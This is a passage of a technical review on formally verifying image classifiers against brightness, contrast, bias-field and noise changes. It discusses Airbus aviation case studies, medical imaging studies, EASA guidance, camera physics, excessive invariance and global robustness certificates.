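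Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that their method works better on aligned pictures, such as these faces, than on natural photographs. They describe methods like that of Li and colleagues as interpretable but limited to changes chosen in advance. That limit is an advantage for a brightness certificate, because the user needs to know which shifts the proof covers.

### How often a random change alters the label

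Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes under which a network still gives the right label. It measures average behaviour, so a high value does not rule out changes that cause a wrong label. In the toy network, if every shift between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, the network gives the right label for 90% of them.

| Claim | Classifier | What must hold | Toy network, shifts up to 0.1 |
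|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | original | the label stays the same at every shift | false |
| Smoothed worst case | vote over random copies | the winning label stays the same at every shift | true, with σ = 0.1 |
| Average case | original | the label survives a given share of random shifts | 90% survive |

The second and third claims are closely related because the probability p in smoothing is an average over random shifts for the original network, and the theorem uses this average to establish a worst-case claim about the vote.

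Random testing cannot prove that no brightness shift changes the label. If 1,000 random shifts leave the label unchanged, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 0.7% of shifts change it. The failure rates that Pei and colleagues measured with VeriVis are also averages, but they have no sampling error for the images tested because VeriVis checked every shift by a whole number of brightness levels.

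In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimated the average case for two networks on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images in nine classes. They report two brightness settings, marked plus and minus, which presumably mean lightening and darkening.

| Network | Brightness + | Brightness − |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.84% | 76.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.91% | 77.03% |

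ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly, so its score fell by about 28 points in one setting and 14 in the other. The study's formula counts a prediction as a success only if it matches the true label, so some of the failures are images that the network misclassified before any change in brightness.

The paper does not state how large the brightness changes were, so the percentages are hard to apply to a particular microscope or to compare with a certificate for a given β. The percentages do show that both networks often fail under the tested changes. A hospital that knew how the brightness of its own images varied could repeat the measurement with that distribution to estimate how often to expect errors, which cannot be determined from a worst-case certificate.

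## Case studies in aviation, driving and medicine

A few research groups have applied these checks to networks built for practical use. In the most detailed study, Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, verified one of several Airbus networks that could alert pilots to objects on the ground. Airbus developed these networks using footage of 400 flights, which it had filmed over two years for a project on aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously.

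### The Airbus classifier

The network assigns each picture to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). Elboher and colleagues cut greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels from the footage, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly. It is a prototype that Airbus does not intend to put into products.

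The researchers tested each correctly classified picture with five sizes of brightness shift, from 0.1 to 0.5, and four sizes of pixel noise, from 0.05 to 0.2, alone and in combination. They put the extra input layer described earlier in front of the network and ran the verifier Marabou. Each query to Marabou was a single question, such as whether the label stays the same under every brightness shift of up to 0.3 combined with noise of up to 0.05. The time limits were 22,500 seconds (six and a quarter hours) per query and 80 hours per picture.

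### Skipping most of the queries

Counting zero, there are six limits for the shift and five for the noise, which makes 30 combinations per picture. Most of them don't need a separate query because the ranges are nested. A proof for one combination still holds if either range shrinks, and a counterexample remains a counterexample if either range grows.

The search starts with no shift and the highest noise level. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the same noise level also fails with every larger shift, so the search moves to the next lower noise level. If Marabou finds a proof, the same shift is also safe at every lower noise level, so the search moves to the next larger shift. Once only one row or column of the grid is left, the search switches to binary search.

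Suppose the prediction for a picture survives every shift without noise, survives noise of 0.05 with shifts of up to 0.3, and fails with any more noise. The first three queries, at noise of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, return counterexamples. The next four, at noise of 0.05 with shifts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, return proofs, and the eighth, with a shift of 0.4, returns a counterexample. One or two more queries settle the shifts of 0.4 and 0.5 without noise, so at most ten queries answer all 30 questions.

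With m limits for each quantity, the number of queries the search needs grows in proportion to m rather than m², if none times out. The whole study took 13,231 queries, about 12 per picture, and the other 59% of the answers were deduced without a query. For changes in contrast, where only one quantity varies, repeated halving saved 62% of the queries.

A timeout allows no deduction in either direction, which leaves a small gap in the results. At noise of 0.2, the study lists two proofs for a shift of 0.2 but only one for a shift of 0.1, although a proof for the larger shift also covers the smaller one. The search applies a proof to lower noise levels but not to smaller shifts.

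### What Marabou proved

The analysis of 48 pictures did not finish in time, so the percentages below are shares of the other 1,097.

| Largest shift | No noise | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 21.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 17.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 13.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
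| 0.5 | 87.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Marabou settled all of these pictures for shifts without noise. At 0.5 it proved 958 stable and refuted 139, and a proof took 84 seconds on average. Dividing the 958 by all 1,342 test pictures gives a certified accuracy of 71.4%. If the 48 unfinished pictures were all stable, the figure would be 75.0%.

The results in the noise columns are less certain. With noise of 0.05 and no shift, Marabou proved 235 pictures stable and 325 unstable, and left 537 undecided, so the true share of stable pictures could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

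The contrast test scales each pixel's distance from a mean value of 0.2585. Marabou proved the network robust on 96.3% of all 1,145 pictures at a setting of 0.1, 73.3% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9. Elboher and colleagues describe the network as similarly robust to contrast and brightness, but at 0.5 it was less robust to contrast, even though contrast changes the pixels less. At that setting, contrast moves a white pixel by 0.37 and a black one by 0.13, while the brightness shift can move every pixel by 0.5. Even if the network failed on all 48 pictures that Marabou did not finish checking for brightness, it would still be robust to the shift on 83.7% of pictures.

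The encoding does not clip pixel values, so shifts this large can push many of them out of range. A mean of 0.2585 suggests that the pictures are fairly dark, and darkening a picture with that average by 0.5 gives it an average of about −0.24. In a real image file, the same change would turn every pixel below 0.5 black and might erase the object. The proofs at 0.5 therefore cover many pictures that no camera could record, and some of the 139 counterexamples may also be such pictures.

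These results also come from a single trained network, and retraining could change them greatly. In the seed tests by Le and Cao described earlier, the certified shares of the ten MNIST networks differed by up to 83 percentage points.

### Is noise really worse than brightness?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. This result was inevitable for noise and brightness shifts of equal size, because the allowed noise includes every such shift.

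The comparison is more informative at unequal sizes. Noise of 0.05 changed the label of at least 325 pictures, while a shift ten times as large changed it for 139. But the noise consists of 1,024 numbers, one per pixel, and the verifier looks for the worst combination. The rule given earlier for random weights implies that the worst noise moves a unit connected to all 1,024 pixels about √1,024 = 32 times as far as a shift of the same size. Noise of 0.05 would then have the same effect as a shift of 1.6, more than the distance from black to white. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide, but we should expect most networks to look much weaker against worst-case noise than against a shift.

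The noise in a real camera is not chosen to produce the worst combination of pixel changes, and shrinking the picture can also reduce the noise. Each pixel of the small picture represents a 7 by 7 block of original pixels. If the program averages those 49 values, independent random noise falls to about a seventh of its size, while a uniform brightness shift stays the same.

The study therefore does not show whether sensor noise or changing light is the greater danger on a taxiway. Answering that would require measuring both on the actual camera and testing the network with typical noise. Elboher and colleagues find their result reassuring because engineers can filter out some sensor noise, whereas weather and time of day are hard to predict. The table's brightness column alone supports that view, apart from the problem with clipping.

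Without noise, changing the brightness limit has only a minor effect, and allowing shifts of up to 0.4 refuted 109 pictures. With noise of 0.05, allowing the same shifts raised the number of refuted pictures from 325 to 533. The study's appendix describes the effect of the limit as minor, which does not match the result with noise.

### Finding the runway from the air

Another Airbus team worked on the landing approach. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, a study also titled *VerifIoU*, verified a small network that draws a box around the runway. There is no label to preserve here, so they defined success by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one:

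overlap score = shared area / total area covered by the two boxes.

The score is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The proof must show that the score stays at or above 0.5 throughout the brightness range.

The proof first uses a verifier to compute an interval for each of the four edges of the predicted box, then finds the lowest score those intervals allow. Plain interval arithmetic is too loose for the second step. Suppose the true box is 10 units wide, and the predicted box matches it except that its right edge lies somewhere between 8 and 10. The score can't fall below 0.8. Interval arithmetic gets 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67, because it pairs the smallest shared area with the largest predicted box, even though the same edge determines both. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by relying on the fact that the score never rises as an edge moves away from its true position.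 The lowest score therefore occurs with each edge at one end of its interval, so checking those combinations gives the exact minimum.

The aviation case study used 40 synthetic images of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, at 256 by 256 pixels. CROWN gave the best results for the first step. Much like DeepPoly, it bounds each layer with straight lines.

| Largest shift | CROWN, exact overlap | CROWN, interval overlap | Plain intervals in the network |
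|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% | 0% |
| 0.006 | 86.1% | 38.9% | 0% |
| 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% | 0% |

The middle columns show how much precision a verifier can lose after the network has finished. A shift of 0.008 is only about two brightness levels in an image file. For shifts by whole levels, running the network on five versions of each picture would have shown exactly whether the prediction changed.

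Cohen and colleagues also followed an aircraft's approach to the runway and found that the network was unstable when it was far away. For one distant picture and a shift of 0.002, CROWN's lower bound on the overlap was 0.34. Because CROWN's bounds can be loose, this figure shows that the proof failed but doesn't show that the network did.

A landing system also needs the aircraft's position. One proposed design passes the part of the picture inside the box to a second network, which locates the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues (2023), who had verified a network for that second stage.

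| Share of pictures proved | Shift, first stage | Shift, second stage | Shift, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The last column is the smaller of the two shifts, a combination Cohen and colleagues call naive. It can overstate what the two proofs guarantee together. If each stage is proved for 80% of the pictures but the proofs fail on different ones, only 60% pass both. A brightness change may also move the box and so change the picture the second network receives, which a proof for one fixed crop does not cover.

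### Steering a car

In the driving tests described earlier, as in the runway study, the researchers had to choose how much error to tolerate. Wang and colleagues allowed the steering angle to change by up to 30 degrees, while Pei and colleagues counted any change of more than 0.1 in the steering output as a failure, so neither study's percentages mean much without its tolerance.

Steering errors add up over a video, whereas a label is right or wrong for each picture separately. A car can leave its lane even if the error in every frame is within the tolerance, because the errors may all point to the left. A certificate for a single frame would therefore need a tolerance derived from how the car moves.

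### Medical images

X-ray exposure and the lighting of skin photographs vary between clinics, so a brightness shift is a natural change to test. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested such shifts on networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or sort skin lesions into seven classes. They examined the worst case, which the bowel tissue study described earlier did not. Their undated manuscript is on DiSanto's own website and lists no journal or conference.

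The case studies use two small networks for each task, trained on 28-by-28-pixel pictures, with accuracies between 68.83% and 83.49%. Each network was tested on 20 pictures it classified correctly, with two sizes of clipped shift and two sizes of pixel noise. Marabou and α,β-CROWN were both run on the resulting 320 problems.

Marabou and α,β-CROWN agreed on all 249 problems that both could decide. Marabou, given 120 seconds per problem, left 71 undecided. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of those, finding counterexamples for 62 and proofs for six.

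DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise does, the opposite of the Airbus finding. For one of the pneumonia networks, the tools reported 23 counterexamples under shifts and one under noise. Shifts cannot do more damage than noise of equal size, but here the shifts were 5 and 10 brightness levels, while the noise was between 1 and 5.

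A second reason for doubt is that the manuscript says it is difficult to make standard verifiers respect a single brightness number shared by all pixels, but does not explain how its program did so. If the verifiers received a separate interval for each pixel, the "brightness" results are noise results at 5 and 10 levels. That would also explain why shifts produced more undecided cases, even though a problem with one unknown should usually be easier.

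The totals are inconsistent too. The manuscript reports 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided runs, but its table comparing the two tools adds up to 406, 160 and 74. Testing every version of each picture could resolve most of these problems with little effort, since a shift of up to 10 whole levels gives only 21 versions.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. It expects a company seeking approval to verify that a trained network is stable under ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. Formal methods, which include verifiers, are one possible way to show robustness. EASA calls them promising but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

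"Local" here means one input at a time, as in the Airbus study. EASA wants stability verified throughout the conditions the system is meant to operate in, and proofs for 1,097 separate pictures do not cover those conditions. These objectives also do not set a brightness range, so the company would have to derive β from the intended conditions itself.

EASA uses stronger wording for a later step, when engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer, sometimes with a different number format. They then have to verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they established before, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, "e.g. formal methods". They also have to assess differences in hardware and mathematical libraries, unless they carry out the complete verification on the aircraft's own platform. Those differences include rounding effects that can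 invalidate a certificate.

EASA had already explored formal methods with Collins Aerospace. Their joint 2023 report describes a trial on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They concluded that formal methods can assess stability and robustness, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA wrote in its AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal rules, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular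 areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

The software that produces the evidence may need approval as well. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) argues that an AI-based tool should go through qualification if people rely on its output for safety without checking it independently. Marabou is not AI-based, but the same concern applies because a verifier can have bugs. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that writes out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

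## What a passed check leaves open about real lighting and correctness

A brightness certificate doesn't establish that a classifier will give the right label when the light changes, which is what its users want to know. Real lighting changes seldom add the same amount to every pixel, and a stable label can still be wrong.

### How light changes pixel values

A camera sensor measures the light that reaches it from each point of a scene. For a matt surface, this is the illumination E times the surface's reflectance r, the share of light it sends back. With a constant k for the lens and the exposure time, the sensor's reading is

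s = kEr.

Doubling E doubles every reading, so a uniform change of light is a gain, and a perfectly black point stays black.

Image files usually store an encoded value instead of the reading itself. A common approximation is the power law v = s^(1/2.2), which reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones. If the light changes by a factor g, the stored value becomes

(gs)^(1/2.2) = g^(1/2.2) · v.

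This is still a gain because every pixel is multiplied by the same factor, but that factor is closer to 1 than the factor by which the light changed.

| Change in light | Gain in the file | Pixel of 0.2 becomes | Pixel of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| half | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| double | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| four times | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

When the light doubles, the darker pixel rises by 0.07 and the lighter one by 0.19. No single shift b produces both increases, so a certificate for shifts does not cover doubled light. The gains from 0.5 to 2 that VeriVis can check correspond to light between 4.6 times weaker and 4.6 times stronger.

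A proof that used pixel intervals also holds for a limited range of gains. If β is 0.1 and the lightest pixel is 0.8, every gain from 0.875 to 1.125 keeps each pixel inside its interval. The looser method therefore proves that the prediction survives real light from about 25% weaker to 30% stronger, which the more precise method does not prove.

Stray light inside a lens comes closer to a shift, since it adds roughly the same amount to every sensor reading. But the encoding then stretches the dark tones, so adding 0.01 raises the stored value by about 0.046 for a reading of 0.01 and by about 0.007 for a reading of 0.5.

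A shift would be the right model if the file stored logarithms, because log(gs) = log g + log s. In their medical study, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam use a shift to represent both X-ray exposure and the lighting of skin photographs. A shift suits an X-ray if the imaging system took the logarithm of its readings, but an ordinary photograph of skin calls for a gain. They acknowledge that a shift covers only one kind of variation between clinics.

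### Camera compensation

Many cameras also adjust their exposure when the light changes, so the brightness of a room can be a poor guide to the brightness of the picture. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured this on a low-cost robot arm with two cameras as the light on the workspace fell from 519 to 45 lux. With a fixed exposure, the power law predicts that the front camera's average pixel value would have fallen from 161 to about 53.

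| Camera | Mean brightness, normal light | Mean brightness, low light | Contrast, normal light | Contrast, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 161.3 | 155.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
| Wrist | 161.6 | 130.4 | 34.3 | 31.6 |

On a scale from 0 to 255, the front camera's mean value fell by only 3% and the wrist camera's by 19%. Converting these values back to light with the same power law gives drops of 7% and 38%, although the workspace had lost 91% of its light.

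Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which most likely explains the difference. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, so this remains an inference. The robot picked up a ball and placed it in a basket in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. Its control programs received hardly any dark pictures, so this result does not show that they can handle them.

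Contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values, also changed. A pure gain would lower it by the same percentage as the mean, and a pure unclipped shift would leave it unchanged. On the wrist camera, the mean fell by 19% and the contrast by 8%, which matches neither. On the front camera, the contrast rose. These figures are averages over videos of a moving arm, and Cowling had also replaced the room's lamps with screened daylight, which changed the colour and direction of the light. The comparison is therefore a realistic example of a room getting darker, but not a clean test of either formula.

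Anyone choosing β should therefore measure brightness in the camera's pictures, not in the room. The wrist camera's mean pixel value changed by 31 levels, or 0.12, whereas the lux readings and the power law would have predicted about 0.42. Automatic exposure may also darken the rest of the picture when a large white object enters the view, even though the light has not changed.

Cowling recommends recording the camera settings, which can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera, and comparing new pictures with the training pictures. In this experiment, the front camera's pictures in normal light were 47% more saturated than the training pictures, even though the lux level was the same.

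### Shadows, highlights and direction

Shifts, gains and gamma corrections all compute a pixel's new value from its old value alone, so two pixels that start out equal stay equal. In a real scene, moving a lamp can make them differ. One of two matching patches on a white wall may fall into shadow, and the bright spot on a shiny cup moves across its surface. A brightness shift cannot produce these changes, however large β is.

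In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) compared simple image edits with simulated light. They used ray-traced images of virtual houses, with each view shown under ten lighting conditions. They trained networks to recognise the lighting as well as the content, then tested how well the learned features worked for classifying ordinary photographs.

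With ray-traced light, the extra training task raised accuracy from 20.23% to 21.70%. When edits to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma replaced the ray-traced light, accuracy rose by 0.42 and 0.49 points on two sets of training pictures, no more than the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such edits only roughly approximate real lighting, which depends on the shapes and materials in the scene. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how useful the pictures are for training, not how closely the edits match real light.

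*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with CARROT, a robot controller that has a lightness shift built into its design. CARROT makes eight copies of each picture, with lightness values spaced 0.25 apart on a loop that runs from black to white and back. Shifting the picture's lightness by 0.25 only changes the order of the copies. The network treats all the copies alike and then takes the highest value across them, so the shift doesn't change the result.

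This guarantee covers only shifts by a multiple of 0.25 that keep every pixel in range. If a picture's lightest and darkest pixels differ by more than 0.75, the guarantee covers only the unshifted picture. The table shows how often the robot completed its task under changes outside the guarantee.

| Test | Ordinary controller | CARROT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original light | 87.3% | 88.1% |
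| Simulation, lightness lowered by 0.25 and clipped | 44.3% | 78.8% |
| Simulation, varied strength, direction, colour and shadow | 40.9% | 70.2% |
| Real robot, original light | 87% | 87% |
| Real robot, dimmer light from the side | 23% | 73% |

In the last test, the average lightness of the pictures fell by 27% at one camera and 35% at the other. Building in the shift clearly helped with lighting changes that are not shifts, but it did not fully protect the controller. A proof about shifts alone could not reveal the drop from 88.1% to 70.2% in simulation. The real-robot figures come from 30 attempts per condition. The light changed in both strength and direction, so how much each contributed to the ordinary controller's failures is unknown.

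A classifier may work well in real light even if no proof covers it. *Evaluation of Winning Solutions of 2025 Low Power Computer Vision Challenge* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 64 kinds of object in normal light, low light and light from behind. The winning classifier was 97.4% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the organisers' baseline. These figures are averages over all the lighting conditions, so they don't give the worst case for any one object, and some of the pictures were synthetic.

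Changes in the brightness of fixed lamps can, in principle, be modeled exactly. The sensor readings under several lamps are the sum of the readings under each lamp alone, including shadows and highlights. A verifier could therefore have one input per lamp, with an interval for its strength, and a first layer whose weights come from photographs taken with one lamp on at a time. It would also have to bound the camera's encoding of sensor readings as pixel values, and the proof would not cover a lamp that moves.

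### Bias fields

Bias fields, which appeared earlier in a competition benchmark, let brightness vary across a picture in a less demanding way. They began as a model of uneven signal strength in MRI scans. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) showed how to verify a network against such patterns. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) trained networks to withstand them.

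Take a picture with n rows and m columns. The field multiplies the pixel in row i and column j by

B(i, j) = Σ a_tg · (i/n)^t · (j/m)^g,

where t and g each run from 0 to 3. This gives 16 coefficients a_tg, and each has its own interval. If only the constant a₀₀ can vary, the field is an ordinary gain. Adding a constant field instead of multiplying by it gives a brightness shift.

Because the picture is fixed, each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the 16 coefficients, so the added layer described earlier still works, with 16 inputs instead of one. Henriksen and Lomuscio clip the layer's output.

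The limits let the constant range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and every other coefficient from −ε/15 to ε/15. In the corner where i = n and j = m, all the powers equal 1, so the gain can range from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. In the opposite corner, the range is close to 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a bias-field benchmark with ε = 0.06, which allows gains from 0.88 to 1.12, and gave the tools five minutes per problem.

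The extra inputs rule out some of the methods that work for a single b. Following the line exactly requires a single unknown, and halving each of 16 intervals just once makes 65,536 pieces. Bounds based on formulas cope better. The training method of Henriksen and Lomuscio needs computation equivalent to about

(number of output bounds) + 2 · (number of inputs) + 3

ordinary runs of the network for each picture, before it adjusts the weights. With ten output bounds, that is 15 runs for one brightness number and 45 for a bias field. The 2021 verifier handled networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs, including ones for ImageNet.

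Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that, for a brightness shift, plain intervals gain nothing from the added layer. They compared two ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. One used plain intervals to bound the hidden layers, and the other used straight-line formulas in the 16 coefficients. Both used formulas for the final bounds. The values of ε below are presumably percentages.

| ε | Ordinary training, certified | Intervals, ordinary accuracy | Intervals, certified | Formulas, ordinary accuracy | Formulas, certified |
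|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 79.6% | 75.1% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 46.3% | 35.2% | 76.6% | 62.9% |

The network was 82.9% accurate before this training. For pixel noise, loose intervals tend to train better networks than tighter bounds do, but here the tighter bounds do better, probably because all the pixels depend on the same 16 numbers and intervals discard that connection. On a set of brain scans, at the largest ε, the formulas raised the certified share from 44.3% to 96.6%.

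Training with formulas took eight to nine times as long as ordinary training on this network. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it took about 23 times as long (703 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 31).

Current software supports these checks. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, covers bias fields, gamma changes and noise. It recommends testing the original picture first, then those at the lower and upper bounds, and running the full analysis only if both steps succeed. Testing the bounds can save time by finding a failure early, but it cannot replace the full analysis, because the toy network gives the right label at both ends of its range and the wrong one in between.

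Bias fields still cannot produce a sharp shadow. Under the limits above, the gain can change by at most 0.8ε across the picture, and its slope never exceeds 1.6ε per picture width. With ε = 0.4 and a picture 32 pixels wide, the gain can therefore differ by at most 0.02 between neighbouring pixels in a row. A shadow that halves the light lowers the gain from 1 to 0.73, often within a pixel or two. Separate pixel intervals cover a sharp shadow if it changes no pixel by more than β. But a shadow that halves the light lowers a pixel of 0.6 by 0.16, far more than the 8/255 (about 0.03) for which the best CIFAR-10 networks have proofs.

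### A stable label can be wrong

Suppose a classifier returns "dog" for every picture. Its label never changes, so it passes every brightness, bias-field and noise check. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both stable and correct, which here means only the pictures of dogs. With ten equally common classes, 100% of the classifier's predictions are stable, but its certified accuracy is 10%.

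Clipping can partly force any classifier into this behaviour. Let m be the value of the darkest pixel in a picture. If β is at least 1 − m, the largest shift takes every pixel to 1, so the range contains a blank white image. A certificate for that picture then proves that the classifier gives it the same label as the blank image. Two such pictures with different predicted labels therefore cannot both be certified, since the blank image has only one label.

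The same happens with black. A dim photograph whose lightest pixel is 0.4 turns completely black at a shift of −0.4. Among pictures that reach the same blank image, the verifier can certify only those that share one label, because the network gives that image a single prediction. If ten classes are equally common among these pictures, certified accuracy on them is at most 10%, however good the network is. The Airbus study avoids this conflict at a shift of 0.5 only because its formula does not clip pixel values.

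This limits how large β can sensibly be, and the limit differs from picture to picture. Objects may become unrecognisable well before the picture is completely white. A failed check at a large β can therefore be the right result, because the brightened picture may no longer contain enough detail to identify the object.

Rounding creates a similar limit for gains. The networks without biases described earlier keep their label at every positive gain. But in an 8-bit file, a gain below 1/510 rounds every pixel to 0. Such a network then gives every class a score of zero, so its label is no longer meaningful.

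### Excessive invariance

Some certificates guarantee the same prediction even for pictures whose true label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this kind of error, where a network's output stays the same although the picture's content has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that it also affects networks with certificates.

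Researchers studied an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel may change by up to 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

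| Altered digits | Share that people read as a different digit | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original digit's label 96% of the time. The proof was correct because the network's label stayed the same, but in many cases the picture now showed another digit.

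Once the allowed change is large enough to turn one digit into another, a network can't both pass the check and label every picture correctly. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against pixel noise makes this problem worse. When people gave digits a new label after changes within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with them on 33% of those digits, while a network trained adversarially at that limit agreed on none. These percentages are rough because they come from only 21 digits.

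The result affects the 94% certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues reached on MNIST at a limit of 0.3. If people would relabel about 21% of digits at that limit, then at least 15% of the test digits (94 + 21 − 100) have a certificate that covers an image of a different digit. The guarantee for uniform brightness shifts still holds, but the training was too strict, because it required the network to keep the original label even on images of other digits.

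One remedy is to train on more varied pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often. Networks that were also trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

Another answer, suggested by later work on lighting, is to certify only changes that leave a picture's content alone. An unclipped brightness shift preserves every difference between pixels, so it can't turn a 3 into a 5. A proof that keeps one b for the whole picture avoids most of the problem, but a proof through pixel intervals with the same β may not. Bias fields also change pictures smoothly, although with ε = 0.4 the gain in one corner can fall to 0.2, which may hide a small object there.

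Even a pure brightness shift can change the correct label if the label depends on brightness, as in the earlier example of day and night. We cannot determine mathematically which changes should preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining a distance between pictures that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

### From one image to every image

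Each certificate covers only one picture, but a classifier in use receives new ones. A stronger property would require every possible picture to keep its label under every shift of up to β. With clipping, only a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label has this property. If β is 0.1, ten successive shifts of 0.1 turn any picture white. If none of those shifts changes the label, the original picture must have the same label as the white one. The same argument works for a smaller β, with more shifts. Without clipping, the argument fails. For example, a network that subtracts the image's average from every pixel gives each picture the same label before and after any shift.

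*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, weakens the property to make it achievable. It requires stability only for pictures whose margin is at least some number δ, and the goal is to find the smallest δ that works. Once δ is known, one can check a new picture by running the network once. If δ is 5 and the picture's margin is 6, no brightness change in the stated range can alter the label. If the margin is 3, such a change may or may not alter it.

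VHAGaR places two copies of the network side by side, giving one an unknown picture and the other the same picture after the change. It then searches for the picture with the largest margin among those whose label the change can alter. This search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, a 0 or 1 for each ReLU records whether it is off or on.

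A search for actual failures provides a lower bound on δ, and the solver provides an upper bound. These bounds get closer as the program runs, so it can give a valid interval for δ whenever it stops.

For brightness, VHAGaR also uses the sum of each first-layer unit's weights. If the weights add up to a positive number, brightening the picture always raises the unit's weighted sum of pixels, which reduces the number of cases to search. This rule holds only if no pixel clips. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and pixels of 1 and 0.5, a clipped shift of 0.1 lowers the weighted sum from 1.5 to 1.4, although the weights add up to 1. The paper mentions clipping but leaves it out of its formulas. A program that combined this rule with clipping could miss real failures and report a δ that is too low.

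Within three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. These averages cover several kinds of change, not only brightness. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from searching a set of ordinary pictures, so testing on a dataset can badly underestimate the margin a network needs.

The networks had between 20 and 2,077 units, whereas VeeP certified single photographs on networks with up to 600,000 units. The guarantee also covers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. A meaningless picture can raise δ so high that few real photographs reach it. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen note that restricting the guarantee to meaningful pictures would require a formal definition of "meaningful", and there generally isn't one.

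For brightness shifts of ordinary image files, a developer can instead run the exhaustive check on each picture as it arrives. With β = 0.1, the check takes about 0.3 seconds per picture at the speed Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19.

Certified accuracy on a test set estimates certified accuracy on unchecked pictures. If a verifier certifies the correct label for 710 of 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, it would do the same for about 71% of future pictures from the same source, give or take three points. The estimate depends on new pictures resembling the old ones, so a different camera, a new lamp or a change of season can invalidate it.
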